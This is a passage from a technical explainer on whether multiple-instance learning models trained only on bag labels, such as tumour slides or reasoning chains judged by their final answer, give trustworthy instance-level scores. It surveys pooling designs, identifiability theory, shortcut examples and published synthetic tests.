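# Whether models trained only on bag labels give trustworthy instance scores

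## Bags, instances and the scores a bag-trained model gives

A pathology laboratory scans a tissue slide into an image far too large for a neural network to process whole, so software cuts the image into small patches. The diagnosis, "tumour" or "normal", applies to the entire slide, and the patches have no labels of their own. Having pathologists label them all would be prohibitively expensive, according to *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026). A tumour slide typically contains both cancerous and normal patches, while a normal slide contains only normal ones. A model trained to predict the diagnosis also gives each patch a score, and software can display these scores over the tissue as a heatmap. Researchers increasingly use such heatmaps to find candidate abnormal regions as well as to explain predictions.

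That training never compares a patch's score with the patch's true label, so a model could classify slides well and still give its highest scores to healthy tissue. The same doubt about whether to trust the scores arises wherever a model learns from labels on groups and then scores the members, such as the sentences of a review or the steps of a failed attempt at a maths problem.

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is training on labelled groups whose members have no labels. Each group is called a bag and each member an instance. A slide is a large bag, with hundreds to tens of thousands of patches according to *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026). An early application, in the 1990s, was to drug molecules, which can each take many shapes. Chemists could observe whether a molecule had an effect but not which shape produced it, so the molecule was treated as the bag and its shapes as the instances.

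### The standard assumption and its asymmetry

Most of the theory starts from one rule, the standard assumption: a bag is positive if and only if it holds at least one positive instance. Write $y_k$ for the hidden label of instance $k$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and $Y$ for the label of a bag with $K$ instances. Then

$$Y = \max(y_1, \dots, y_K).$$

An instance that makes its bag positive is a key instance. *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), uses the term "witness" instead. The witness rate is the share of instances in positive bags that are positive. It can be very low, averaging 3.7% in one text benchmark in the survey.

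Under the rule, a negative label means that every instance in the bag is negative, whereas a positive label only guarantees that at least one is positive. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, conclude that swapping "positive" and "negative" in such a problem changes its meaning, though the swap is harmless in ordinary classification. For example, a bag of ten instances with two possible labels each has 1,024 possible label assignments. A negative bag label leaves only the all-negative assignment, while a positive bag label rules out only that assignment and leaves the other 1,023.

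Many real problems break the rule that one positive instance makes a bag positive. A photograph of a beach needs both sand and water, since sand alone could be a desert, and a traffic jam needs more than one car. Carbonneau and colleagues use the term "collective assumption" for all cases in which more than one instance defines the bag label.

In learning from label proportions, the bag label is a fraction or a count. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election, where each ballot is secret but each region's support rate is public, and the aim is still to classify individuals. For class $c$ and a bag of $m$ instances, *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (2026) defines the label as $\alpha_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathbb{I}(y_i = c)$, where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds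 and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the fraction by $m$ gives a sum of hidden instance labels. Such labels carry more information than "at least one". For example, a count of three positives among ten instances leaves 120 possible assignments instead of 1,023, though it still does not identify which three are positive.

### From many instances to one prediction

A bag-trained model needs pooling to turn many instances into one prediction, and the choice of pooling determines what the instance scores can mean. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, distinguish an instance-level approach from an embedding-level one.

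At the instance level, a classifier $f$ turns each instance $x_k$ into a probability $p_k = f(x_k)$, and pooling combines the probabilities into the bag prediction $P$:

$$P_{\text{max}} = \max_k p_k, \qquad P_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k.$$

Max pooling applies the standard assumption directly. Its weakness is that only the top-scoring instance affects the prediction, so training corrects only that instance's score. Once one tumour patch scores near 1, the slide's error is close to zero, and ninety other tumour patches can stay unflagged. Ilse and colleagues saw something similar on colon tissue, where their instance-level classifier tended to select only a small subset of the positive patches.

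Mean pooling, by contrast, can push the scores of negative instances in a positive bag too high. Take a slide with 1,000 patches, one of them cancerous. Perfect patch scores give a bag prediction of 0.001, and the prediction reaches 1 only if every healthy patch also scores 1. When bag labels are proportions, averaging is the natural choice. The classical method, proportion matching, trains the average of the instance predictions to equal the observed fraction.

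The embedding-level approach postpones the decision. The network $f$ maps each instance to a vector of features $h_k$, pooling merges the vectors into one bag vector $z$ (by taking the mean, or the maximum of each coordinate), and a second network $g$ classifies the result:

$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k \quad \text{or} \quad z_m = \max_k h_{km}, \qquad P = g(z).$$

This often classifies bags better, particularly when training data are scarce, but no step of the calculation gives an instance a score.

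Attention pooling, which Ilse and colleagues proposed, keeps the bag vector and replaces the plain mean by a learned weighted average:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)}.$$

Training sets the matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ along with the rest of the network. The weights $a_k$ are positive and sum to one over the bag. A "gated" version multiplies $\tanh(V h_k)$, element by element, by a second learned term, $\text{sigm}(U h_k)$, where sigm maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. It adds this term because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and may be too simple alone. Hashimoto and colleagues still count attention pooling among the most widely used designs. Later variants, additive and conjunctive pooling, keep the attention but compute a class score for every instance.

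### Three different numbers called an instance score

The output of an instance classifier, $p_k$, is the most direct candidate for an instance score. It describes the instance itself, and if the classifier processes each patch alone, a patch gets the same score whichever slide it appears in.

The attention weights in a bag sum to 1, so if a slide holds a hundred equally strong tumour patches, none of them can have a weight above 0.01, while a patch alone in its bag has weight 1 whatever it shows. Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022) stress in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* that the weight also has no sign or class. It may indicate which instances matter, but not which outcome each one supports, and a heavily weighted patch may be pushing the prediction towards "normal". Ilse and colleagues themselves called the weights only a proxy for instance scores. Training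 optimises the weights only for classifying bags, which is one reason that treating them as evidence is problematic.

Attributions are calculated from the trained model. Because a MIL model accepts bags of any size, Early and colleagues remove instances and measure how the prediction $F$ changes. Their "Single" method scores an instance by the prediction for a bag containing only that instance, $F(\{x_k\})$. "One Removed" uses the drop in the prediction when the instance is removed from the bag, $F(X) - F(X \setminus \{x_k\})$, and "Combined" averages the two scores.

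Single, One Removed and Combined can disagree badly on the same model. Suppose a max-pooling model scores three patches 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the first two are tumour. Single scores each patch on its own, so it returns the same numbers. One Removed returns zero for all three, because removing any one patch leaves at least one tumour patch in the bag and the prediction stays at 0.9. Combined averages the two methods and gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. For instances that interact, Early and colleagues sample many subsets of the bag, record the prediction for each, and fit a weighted linear regression whose coefficients become the scores. Li and Su list other attribution methods from the wider literature, such as gradient saliency (how strongly the output responds to small changes in an input) and occlusion.

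However exact, an attribution describes the model. If the model relies on a staining artefact, a faithful attribution will mark the artefact.

### Measuring the scores

The usual summary of a classifier is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score above positives. Bag AUC is computed over bags and instance AUC over instances, so instance AUC requires instance labels, which training never used.

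Bag performance is a poor guide to instance performance. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a model that misclassifies 1% of the instances in every negative bag. Its accuracy is 99% on negative instances but zero on negative bags. Conversely, under the standard assumption, a model can classify every bag correctly even if it finds only one key instance in each positive bag.

Even instance AUC can be misleadingly high when it pools instances from different bags. For example, a score could give every patch the correct diagnosis of its slide. On one normal slide of 100 patches and one tumour slide with 10 tumour patches and 90 normal ones, its AUC over all 200 patches would be 0.76, because the tumour patches score higher than every patch on the normal slide and tie with the normal patches on their own slide. Within the tumour slide, the AUC would be 0.5, because the score contains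 no information about where the tumour is.

Accuracy is a worse measure when positives are rare. If 100 of 10,000 patches are cancerous, a model that calls every patch normal is 99% accurate, while a model that finds 90 of the cancerous patches and wrongly flags 5% of the normal ones is about 95% accurate. Recall, the share of positive instances that a model finds, is 0% for the first model and 90% for the second. Precision, the share of flagged instances that are positive, is only 15% for the second model, because it flags 585 patches to find those 90. Because accuracy hides these differences, Carbonneau and colleagues compared methods on the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.26 for the second model) and on the average of the accuracies for each class.

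Where an expert has outlined the tumour, evaluators can also measure overlap, which is the area shared by the outline and the prediction divided by the total area they cover. Many heatmaps are never checked this way. For *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists reviewed the heatmaps by eye and found them consistent with tumour-relevant regions, but the paper presents this as qualitative evidence, not pixel-level validation.

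Scores can rank instances correctly without being calibrated. They are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the instances scored 0.8 are positive. It is common to rescale each slide's scores to run from 0 to 1 before drawing the map, as that paper does. The rescaled scores can't be calibrated, because the top patch of a healthy slide also scores 1.

Some tests need no instance labels. Li and Su call a set of patches sufficient if keeping only that set roughly preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction substantially. These tests are useful, but they check a score against the model's own output, so a set of healthy patches could pass both.

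How good the instance scores have to be depends on how they are used. If a pathologist will inspect the twenty top-ranked patches, only the order matters, mostly near the top. The pathologist can discard false alarms but may miss tumour further down the list. Labelling instances is harder because it needs a threshold that holds across slides, and no expert checks each decision. Training a second model on the scores is the most demanding use, because that model learns from their exact values, including any systematic errors. If the second model is an agent and the score is its reward, training moves the agent towards whatever is scored too highly. An instance AUC that justifies a reading aid may be far from sufficient for training a second model.

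### Episodes as bags

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, has a parallel with MIL. An episode, such as a game of chess, is a sequence of steps, each consisting of a situation and the action taken in it. Its return is the total reward, usually the sum of the step rewards, $G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$. Carbonneau and colleagues drew the parallel in 2016 using chess. The agent learns only at the end of the game whether it won, so the game is the bag, the moves are the instances and the result is the bag label. When the bag label is a return, it is a sum of hidden step rewards, so it resembles a label proportion more than a label that is positive when at least one instance is.

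Outcome supervision means training on a label for the whole episode or solution, not on labels for its steps. With language models, the episode is often a written chain of reasoning, and the label is whether the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the chain, while an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole chain. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) treats the outcome reward model as the trivial case of a PRM. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines a PRM more precisely as a model that gives the probability that step $t$ is correct, given the problem and the steps up to and including $t$. The usual training label for a PRM is the position of the first wrong step, because "correct" becomes ambiguous for any step built on a mistake. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies getting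 reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central difficulty with PRMs. Outcome labels are the alternative that is easier to collect.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the correspondence with MIL exact. It takes error as the positive class and uses prefixes, meaning the solution up to a given step, as instances. A prefix is positive if it contains a mistake. If a five-step solution first goes wrong at step three, its prefix labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, but training uses only the label for the whole solution. An error in one prefix remains in every longer one, so the whole solution is positive exactly when some prefix is, which is the standard MIL assumption. The ordering also reduces the number of possible label patterns. A wrong five-step solution allows only five, one for each possible place of the first error, while five unordered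 instances would allow 31.

The same asymmetry applies to solutions and their steps. Every step in an error-free solution is correct, but knowing that a solution contains an error doesn't show which step is wrong. In practice, though, the label is based on the final answer, which can be correct even when some steps are wrong, because two mistakes can cancel out. Negative bags, here the solutions with correct answers, can therefore contain errors, although they were supposed to be the only bags that label their instances with certainty.

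## What bag labels can and cannot determine about instances

Instance scores can be badly wrong even when every bag label is correct and the model predicts all of them. If two ways of labelling the instances imply the same label for every bag that occurs in the data, no amount of bag-labelled data can show which is correct.

### Perfect bag predictions, wrong instance scores

A dataset might contain 100 tumour slides, each with 5 cancerous patches and 95 healthy ones, and 100 normal slides, each with 100 healthy patches. Suppose a max-pooling model gives a score of 1 to the most obvious cancerous patch on each tumour slide and 0 to every other patch. It classifies all 200 slides and 98% of the 20,000 patches correctly, but it misses 400 of the 500 cancerous patches, so its instance recall is 20%. Its instance AUC is 0.6, because the 100 cancerous patches it finds score higher than every healthy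 patch and the 400 it misses tie with them. A flawless patch classifier would also have a slide-level loss of zero, so the loss can't be used to choose between the two models.

That model at least flags cancer. Now suppose that one healthy patch on each tumour slide has a dot of ink, and that no normal slide has one. A model that flags only the ink also classifies all 200 slides correctly. It finds none of the cancer, yet it classifies about 97% of the patches correctly, and its instance AUC is just under 0.5. The ink is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the bag labels in the training data but is not the rule that generates them. Adding a few normal slides with ink would help, but adding more slides from the same laboratory wouldn't, because on those the ink predicts the diagnosis as well as the tumour does.

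Returns are sums of step rewards, and they leave a different kind of gap. Suppose an agent can take two types of step, A and B, with unknown rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$. If an episode contains $n_A$ steps of type A and $n_B$ of type B, its return is

$$G = n_A r_A + n_B r_B.$$

If the two types always occur equally often, say $n$ times each, the return becomes $G = n(r_A + r_B)$, so only the sum of the rewards affects it. Rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) then all predict the same returns. A regression biased toward small coefficients would give (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong for both types if the true rewards are (1, 0).

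A single episode with two A steps and one B step distinguishes the two reward assignments, since its return is 2 if the rewards for A and B are (1, 0) and 1 if they are (0, 1). With more types of step, the returns determine the rewards only if the step counts vary independently enough across episodes (the matrix of counts must have full column rank). The ambiguity is harmless as long as the model only predicts returns for similar episodes, but it matters once an agent trains on the inferred rewards. If the model settled on (0, 1), the agent would learn to repeat B and skip A, although A earned the entire return. Perfect predictions on the old episodes would not reveal this error, because none of those episodes repeated B and skipped A.

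### When instance labels are learnable

Theorists usually pose the question in terms of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class of rules is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough random examples, has probability at least $1-\delta$ of returning a rule whose expected error is within $\epsilon$ of the best in the class. This must hold for every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and for every data distribution under consideration.

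The early results concerned axis-parallel rectangles, a simple class in which an instance is positive if each of its features lies within a fixed range. According to *Learning Theory for Distribution Regression* (2014), Long and Tan proved in 1998 that such rectangles are PAC learnable from bags if the instances in each bag are drawn independently from one distribution and their features are independent. Auer and colleagues then removed the requirement that the features be independent. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary bags, whose instances may depend on each other, so an efficient algorithm for the general case is unlikely to exist.

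Independence between instances helps because it turns bag labels into noisy instance labels. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) describes a result by Blum and Kalai that reduces MIL to ordinary learning with one-sided noise. For example, each patch can inherit the diagnosis of its slide. A cancerous patch then always gets the right label, because it can't occur on a normal slide. A healthy patch sometimes gets the wrong label, but if it is independent of the other patches on its slide, the error doesn't depend on what the patch looks like.

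*Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) considers even approximate independence between the instances in a bag implausible in practice, since a bag usually describes one complex object with internal structure. The paper therefore allows arbitrary dependence and studies only whether a learner can classify bags. It leaves out instance classification because bag labels may not be enough to learn it, as a counterexample in the paper shows. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, then every bag is positive, and the labels give no information about which instances are positive.

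Learning about instances requires some assumption about how they are spread over bags. In *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, Doran and Ray (2014) treated each bag as a distribution over instances and found that a weak assumption is enough in this setting. If every negative instance has a nonzero probability of appearing in some negative bag, a model can learn rules that label instances accurately. They also proved that standard supervised methods can learn to rank instances with low AUC error, which they called surprising, and confirmed this on synthetic and real datasets with instance labels. In *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, Doran and Ray (2016) developed a broader theoretical framework for multiple-instance learning.

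Training a classifier on inherited labels is crude, but it can rank patches well, as the example of the 200 slides without the ink shows. Suppose the healthy patches on tumour slides look just like those on normal slides. Of the 19,500 healthy patches, 9,500 are on tumour slides, so the classifier learns to give a healthy-looking patch about a 49% chance of coming from a tumour slide. It learns to give a cancerous patch a 100% chance, so sorting by this score puts every cancerous patch above every healthy one.

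The scores are not reliable as probabilities, though. With 300 tumour slides and 100 normal ones, the score for healthy patches rises to 74%. The ranking is still perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 now flags every patch. An ink dot that appears only on tumour slides scores 100%, the same as cancer. Doran and Ray's assumption excludes this case.

### Jang and Kwon's test for pooling methods

These results are about data, whereas Jang and Kwon studied model designs in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (2024). They asked which kinds of pooling let a deep network that can learn to classify bags also learn to classify instances. They claim in their appendix that all earlier theory dealt only with bags, which overlooks Doran and Ray's result on instances, but theirs is a more systematic comparison of deep pooling methods.

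Their definitions apply the PAC criterion twice. Let $\mathcal{A}(S)$ be the model that an algorithm returns after training on a sample $S$ of bags, and let the risk $R$ be its expected loss. The algorithm is learnable for bags if

$$\Pr\left[\,\left|R_{\text{bag}}(\mathcal{A}(S)) - \inf_h R_{\text{bag}}(h)\right| \le \epsilon\,\right] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the infimum is the lowest risk that any model in the class can reach. Learnability for instances replaces $R_{\text{bag}}$ by $R_i$, the risk on the instance in position $i$. Jang and Kwon then require both at once: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the bag risk and all the instance risks must be within $\epsilon$ of their best values. Since they hold that a method that can't learn bags can't learn instances either, they assume that bag learning succeeds.

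For bags with independent instances, their condition is that the lowest bag risk equals the sum of the lowest instance risks. For the general case, which also includes bags with dependent instances, it is a weighted sum:

$$\inf_h R_{\text{bag}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \inf R_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i = 1.$$

This leads to a condition that is easier to check. If a model adds anything from outside an instance to that instance's prediction, the result must still be something a function of the instance alone could compute.

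The pooling methods differ in where they use information from the rest of the bag. In the table below, $c$ is a classifier, and $h_k$ and $a_k$ are instance features and attention weights, as before.

| Pooling | Bag prediction | Learnable for independent instances? | Learnable in general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | mean or maximum of $c(h_k)$ | yes | no |
| Embedding | $c$(mean or maximum of $h_k$) | no | no |
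| Attention | $c\left(\sum_k a_k h_k\right)$ | no | no |
| Additive | $\sum_k c(a_k h_k)$ | no | no |
| Conjunctive | $\sum_k a_k\, c(h_k)$ | yes | yes |

Embedding pooling fails because its classifier receives only a mixture of all the instances. Attention and additive pooling fail because the attention weight, which depends on the whole bag, multiplies the features before the classifier processes them, so the same patch can get a different class score on another slide. In conjunctive pooling, the classifier scores each instance's own features, and the weight scales that score afterwards. Plain instance pooling also scores each instance from its own features, but without weights it can't represent bags whose labels depend on relations between instances.

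A model can also break the condition before pooling. Recurrent networks process a sequence in order and carry information forward, so the features of later instances contain information from earlier ones. Positional encodings add information about where an instance lies in the bag. According to Jang and Kwon, two published conjunctive models for text and time series fail for these reasons, despite having the right pooling.

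Their verdict on conjunctive pooling can't mean that it recovers the hidden labels from every dataset. The general case allows any distribution of instances, so it includes the counterexample in which every bag holds both a positive and a negative instance, where every method must fail. Conjunctive pooling also doesn't prevent the ink shortcut, because the model can give the ink a score of 1 and every other patch a score of 0, and put nearly all its attention on the ink.

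The discrepancy starts with how Jang and Kwon define instance risk. They pair each training instance with its bag's label and define the risk through the joint distribution of instances and those labels. Taken literally, this definition counts a healthy patch on a tumour slide as positive, and a model that labels ink on that slide "tumour" is correct. The proof for conjunctive pooling also has a weak step. It equates the loss of a weighted average of the predictions with the weighted average of their losses, but these differ for the usual cross-entropy loss. If two instances in a positive bag have equal weights and predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss of the average prediction is 0.69, while the average of the two losses is 1.20.

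Only the structural part of the theory holds up. A score that depends on the other instances in the bag can help classify the bag correctly and still be wrong about its own instance. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's instance scores, but a model that passes may still miss tumour patches or respond to the ink dot.

### Their experiments with digits and time series

Jang and Kwon tested the theory on bags of ten handwritten digits whose labels depend on combinations of digits. A bag belongs to class 1 if it contains a 3 and a 5, to class 2 if it contains a 1 but no 7, to class 3 if it contains a 1 and a 7, and otherwise to class 0. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

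When predicting bag labels, three instance-pooling models reached macro-F1 scores (the F1 score averaged over the classes) of 0.23 to 0.36. The attention-pooling models reached 0.75 to 0.79 and the conjunctive model 0.75, close to the 0.77 of a network that used all ten images without pooling. So models that average separate instance predictions, or take their maximum, predict bag labels poorly when the label depends on a combination of instances.

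They then compared bag and instance performance for the models with attention:

| Model | Pooling | Bag AUC | Instance AUC | Instance macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | attention | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Loss-Attention | attention | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| SA-AbMILP | attention | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| TransMIL | attention | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Additive MIL | additive | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
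| Conjunctive MIL | conjunctive | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The bag AUCs are nearly the same, while the instance AUCs range from almost chance to 0.95. TransMIL has the highest bag AUC before rounding and the lowest instance AUC. TransMIL and SA-AbMILP are the two models that repeatedly mix information between instances before pooling, so the pattern fits the theory. A further test by Jang and Kwon also fits it. When they made the attention weights more even, the instance AUC of additive pooling rose from 0.77 to 0.85, because nearly equal weights change the features less from one bag to the next. The instance AUC of conjunctive pooling stayed at about 0.95.

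One test of the effect of position used WebTraffic, a synthetic time-series dataset in which the label of each time point is known. Models were scored on how near the top they ranked the relevant time points, with 1 being perfect. A conjunctive model without position information scored 0.676. Feeding the output of a recurrent network to the instance classifier lowered the score to 0.523, but feeding it only to the attention weights raised it to 0.714. Positional encodings showed the same pattern, scoring 0.642 when fed to the classifier and 0.727 when fed to the attention weights.

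This is decent evidence that mixing instances can spoil their scores, though the experiments are small and Jang and Kwon report no error bars. The digit bags don't follow the standard assumption, and they contain nothing like the ink dot that the conjunctive model could have wrongly relied on. Jang and Kwon also say their theory explains why instance-pooling models passed Raff and Holt's synthetic tests and embedding-pooling models failed them.

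Context does not always harm instance scores. Whether a step in a proof is correct depends on the steps before it, so a classifier that ignored them would do badly. Defining the instance as a prefix, as in the correspondence between reasoning steps and MIL described earlier, avoids the conflict because the earlier steps are then part of the instance.

### A loss with the true labels at its minimum

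Jia and colleagues have a theorem about the hidden labels themselves. They assume that the standard assumption holds exactly, and they add a restriction on the data. For any set $S$ of negative instances, let $\mathcal{C}^+(S)$ be the positive bags that contain at least one member of $S$, and $\mathcal{C}^-(S)$ the negative bags that do. Their M-assumption is that a single constant $M$ exists such that, for every $S$ that occurs with nonzero probability,

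$$\frac{\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{C}^+(S))}{\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{C}^-(S))} \le M.$$

The share of positive bags containing any given kind of negative instance may be at most $M$ times the share of negative bags containing it. This assumption resembles Doran and Ray's, but replaces "nonzero" with a fixed limit. An ink dot found on all 100 tumour slides and no normal slide violates it, because the ratio is infinite. If one of the 100 normal slides also has ink, the ratio is 100, and the assumption holds for any $M$ of at least 100.

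The assumption, which Jia and colleagues call mild, can fail in their own application, where an erroneous solution is a positive bag and an error-free prefix is a negative instance. If a maths problem is so hard that the model generating the solutions never solves it without error, correct first steps occur only in erroneous solutions, just as the ink occurs only on tumour slides. If instead every solution starts correctly and one in a hundred stays free of errors to the end, the ratio for those first steps is 99.

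Bag labels alone also cannot confirm the assumption. A pattern that occurs only in positive bags may be a key instance or a violation of the assumption, and distinguishing the two requires knowing whether the instance is positive.

Their pooling method, softmax-weighted-sum (SWS) pooling, combines the instance scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$ into the bag prediction

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

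Unlike attention weights, these weights are computed from the instance scores, so the highest-scoring instance always gets the most weight. The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly high scores dominate. The method approaches max pooling as $\alpha$ approaches zero and mean pooling as $\alpha$ grows. For scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the bag prediction is 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.52 at $\alpha = 1$.

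The theorem concerns the population loss, which is the expected cross-entropy over the full distribution of bags, not over a training sample. If the M-assumption holds and bags have at most $N$ instances, then at a small enough temperature the true instance labels are the unique minimizer of this loss, apart from differences on instances that occur with probability zero. A companion theorem shows that as the loss of a sequence of models approaches the minimum, the probability that a bag contains an instance with a substantially wrong score goes to zero.

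The proof shows that correcting any other set of scores lowers the loss. It starts with positive instances that score below 1. Raising such a score to 1 increases the bag prediction at any temperature. Positive instances occur only in positive bags, where a higher prediction lowers the loss. This step rules out the model that finds only one of five cancerous patches, because under SWS pooling finding the other four brings the bag prediction slightly closer to 1.

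Next come the negative instances that score above 0. Setting them to 0 improves the predictions for negative bags. In positive bags it may lower the prediction a little, but not by much, because a positive instance with a score of 1 already dominates the sum. The possible harm comes only from negative instances with scores near 1. For these, the gain in a negative bag is large, since the model had been confidently wrong about it, and the M-assumption limits how many positive bags can suffer for each negative bag that improves. The gain outweighs the harm if

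$$-\log\big(\alpha(2u+1)\big) + M\log(1-\alpha u) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha < \frac{1}{2(u+1)},$$

where $u$ is the solution of $u e^u = (N-1)/e$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the first term grows without limit and the second goes to zero, so a suitable temperature always exists.

### From the theorem to a trained model

The proof requires low temperatures. With $M = 1$, the inequalities limit the temperature to about 0.23 for bags of up to 10 instances and 0.11 for bags of up to 100. If $M$ is 100, as with the ink that one normal slide also has, the limit for bags of up to 100 instances falls to about 0.01. The limit is always below 0.5, but Jia and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments, so the proof doesn't cover those runs. The inequalities are sufficient but not necessary, so a higher temperature might still work for some data.

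Training on bag labels does not, in general, produce calibrated instance scores. Suppose half of all bags contain one positive and nine identical negative instances, and the other half contain ten of the same negatives. At $\alpha = 1$, scoring every instance with its true label gives a positive bag a prediction of only 0.23. The population loss is lowest when the negatives score about 0.36 instead of 0. The positive instance still ranks first, but the scores are not calibrated.

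Very low temperatures cause the opposite problem. On the tumour slides with five cancerous patches among 100, a model that finds only one patch would reduce its loss per slide by about 0.0036 at $\alpha = 0.1$ if it found the other four, but by less than $2 \times 10^{-7}$ at $\alpha = 0.05$. The true labels still give the unique minimum, but the loss is almost as low for a model that misses 80% of the cancerous patches. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, noting that too low a temperature deprives the other positive instances in a bag of training signal.

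Even where the minimum is clear, training may not reach it. The proof compares a score of 0 with a score of 1, while gradient descent follows the slope at the current score, which is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{p}}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\alpha}\left(\alpha + p_i - \hat{p}\right).$$

For a missed cancerous patch with $p_i = 0$ on a slide with a prediction near 1, the slope is negative at $\alpha = 0.1$, so a small increase in the patch's score would lower the slide's prediction. Training therefore pushes the score down. Jia and colleagues avoid this by treating the weights as constants when they compute the updates. The slope then equals $w_i$, which is always positive but is only about 1 in 22,000 for this patch. They state that their theorems don't show that the practical training procedure reaches the global minimum.

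It is also uncertain, according to Jia and colleagues, whether SWS pooling remains effective for bags of hundreds or thousands of instances. The bags in their experiments typically held no more than a few dozen. However, the temperature limit falls only slowly as bags grow, to about 0.05 for 10,000 instances with $M = 1$.

The theorem also does not specify how many bags are enough, and a sample can differ greatly from the population here. In a real collection of slides, hardly any two patches are identical pixel for pixel, so nearly every healthy patch on a tumour slide appears in only one bag, which is positive. For these patches, the ratio in the M-assumption is infinite within the sample. A network flexible enough to memorise the patches could reach zero training loss by giving every patch the diagnosis of its slide, without locating any tumour. Whether it does so depends on how similarly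 it scores patches that look alike, which the theorem does not cover.

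## Synthetic tests of whether models follow the stated bag rule

The ink dot in the earlier example appears only on tumour slides, so a max-pooling model can mistake it for a key instance and still follow the standard assumption. Other shortcuts rely on something being absent. If every normal slide contained some harmless kind of tissue and no tumour slide did, a model could classify all the training slides correctly by predicting "tumour" whenever that tissue was missing. This would violate the standard assumption, under which a bag is positive exactly when it contains a positive instance, so adding an instance can never turn a positive bag negative.

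Raff and Holt tested whether widely used models follow that restriction. They called their method the "algorithmic unit test", after the small programs software engineers write to check one property of a larger program. Each test is a synthetic dataset with two signals in its training bags. One signal follows the stated bag rule, and the other breaks it but is easier to learn. At test time the easier signal reverses, while the rule stays the same. One of the three tests covers the standard assumption, and the other two cover bags that must contain two different things to be positive.

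### A poison instance that changes sides

In the first test, every instance is a list of 16 random numbers. There are four kinds of instance:

| Kind of instance | Mean of each number | Variance | Training bags that contain it | Test bags that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 1 | all | all |
| Positive, first form | 0 | 3 | positive | positive |
| Positive, second form | 1 | 1 | positive | positive |
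| Poison | −10 | 0.1 | negative | positive |

A positive bag holds one to four positive instances, and each takes one of two forms, chosen by a coin flip. Raff and Holt write that the two forms never occur together in training, but their pseudo-code flips the coin separately for every instance, so just over half of the positive bags would contain both. This discrepancy does not change the logic of the test. The poison is always a negative instance and never changes a bag's true label.

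A model that scores each instance separately and takes the maximum still classifies bags correctly after the change. During training, the poison occurs only in negative bags, so the model learns to give it a low score. At test, the poison appears in the positive bags, but a positive instance there has a higher score, so the maximum does not change. The negative bags now contain only low-scoring background instances.

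A model that merges the instances first can learn a different rule. In a bag with five background instances and one poison instance, the average of each of the 16 numbers is about −1.7, compared with about 0 in a bag without poison. A classifier that receives only these averages can separate the training bags by setting a threshold between the two values and labeling everything above it positive. At test, the positive bags fall below the threshold and the negative bags above it, so the model labels both kinds of bag incorrectly.

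A model fails if its training AUC is above 0.5 and its test AUC is below 0.5. Both conditions are necessary. A model that has learned nothing scores about 0.5 on both sets. A model that ranks the training bags the right way round and the test bags backwards must have relied on a signal that reversed, and the poison is the only signal that reverses in this test.

### Four popular designs give inverted answers

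Raff and Holt trained each deep model on 100,000 bags for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on 10,000 new bags. Two of the models have names that differ only in capitalization. The older one, mi-Net, scores each instance separately and takes the highest score, while MI-Net merges the instances' features before it classifies the bag.

| Model | Route to the bag prediction | Training AUC | Test AUC |
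|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | highest instance score | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | inferred label for each instance | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | merged instance features | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | weighted average of features | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | transformer that mixes instances | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Graph network | links between instances | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | lookup in a learned memory | 0.495 | 0.488 |

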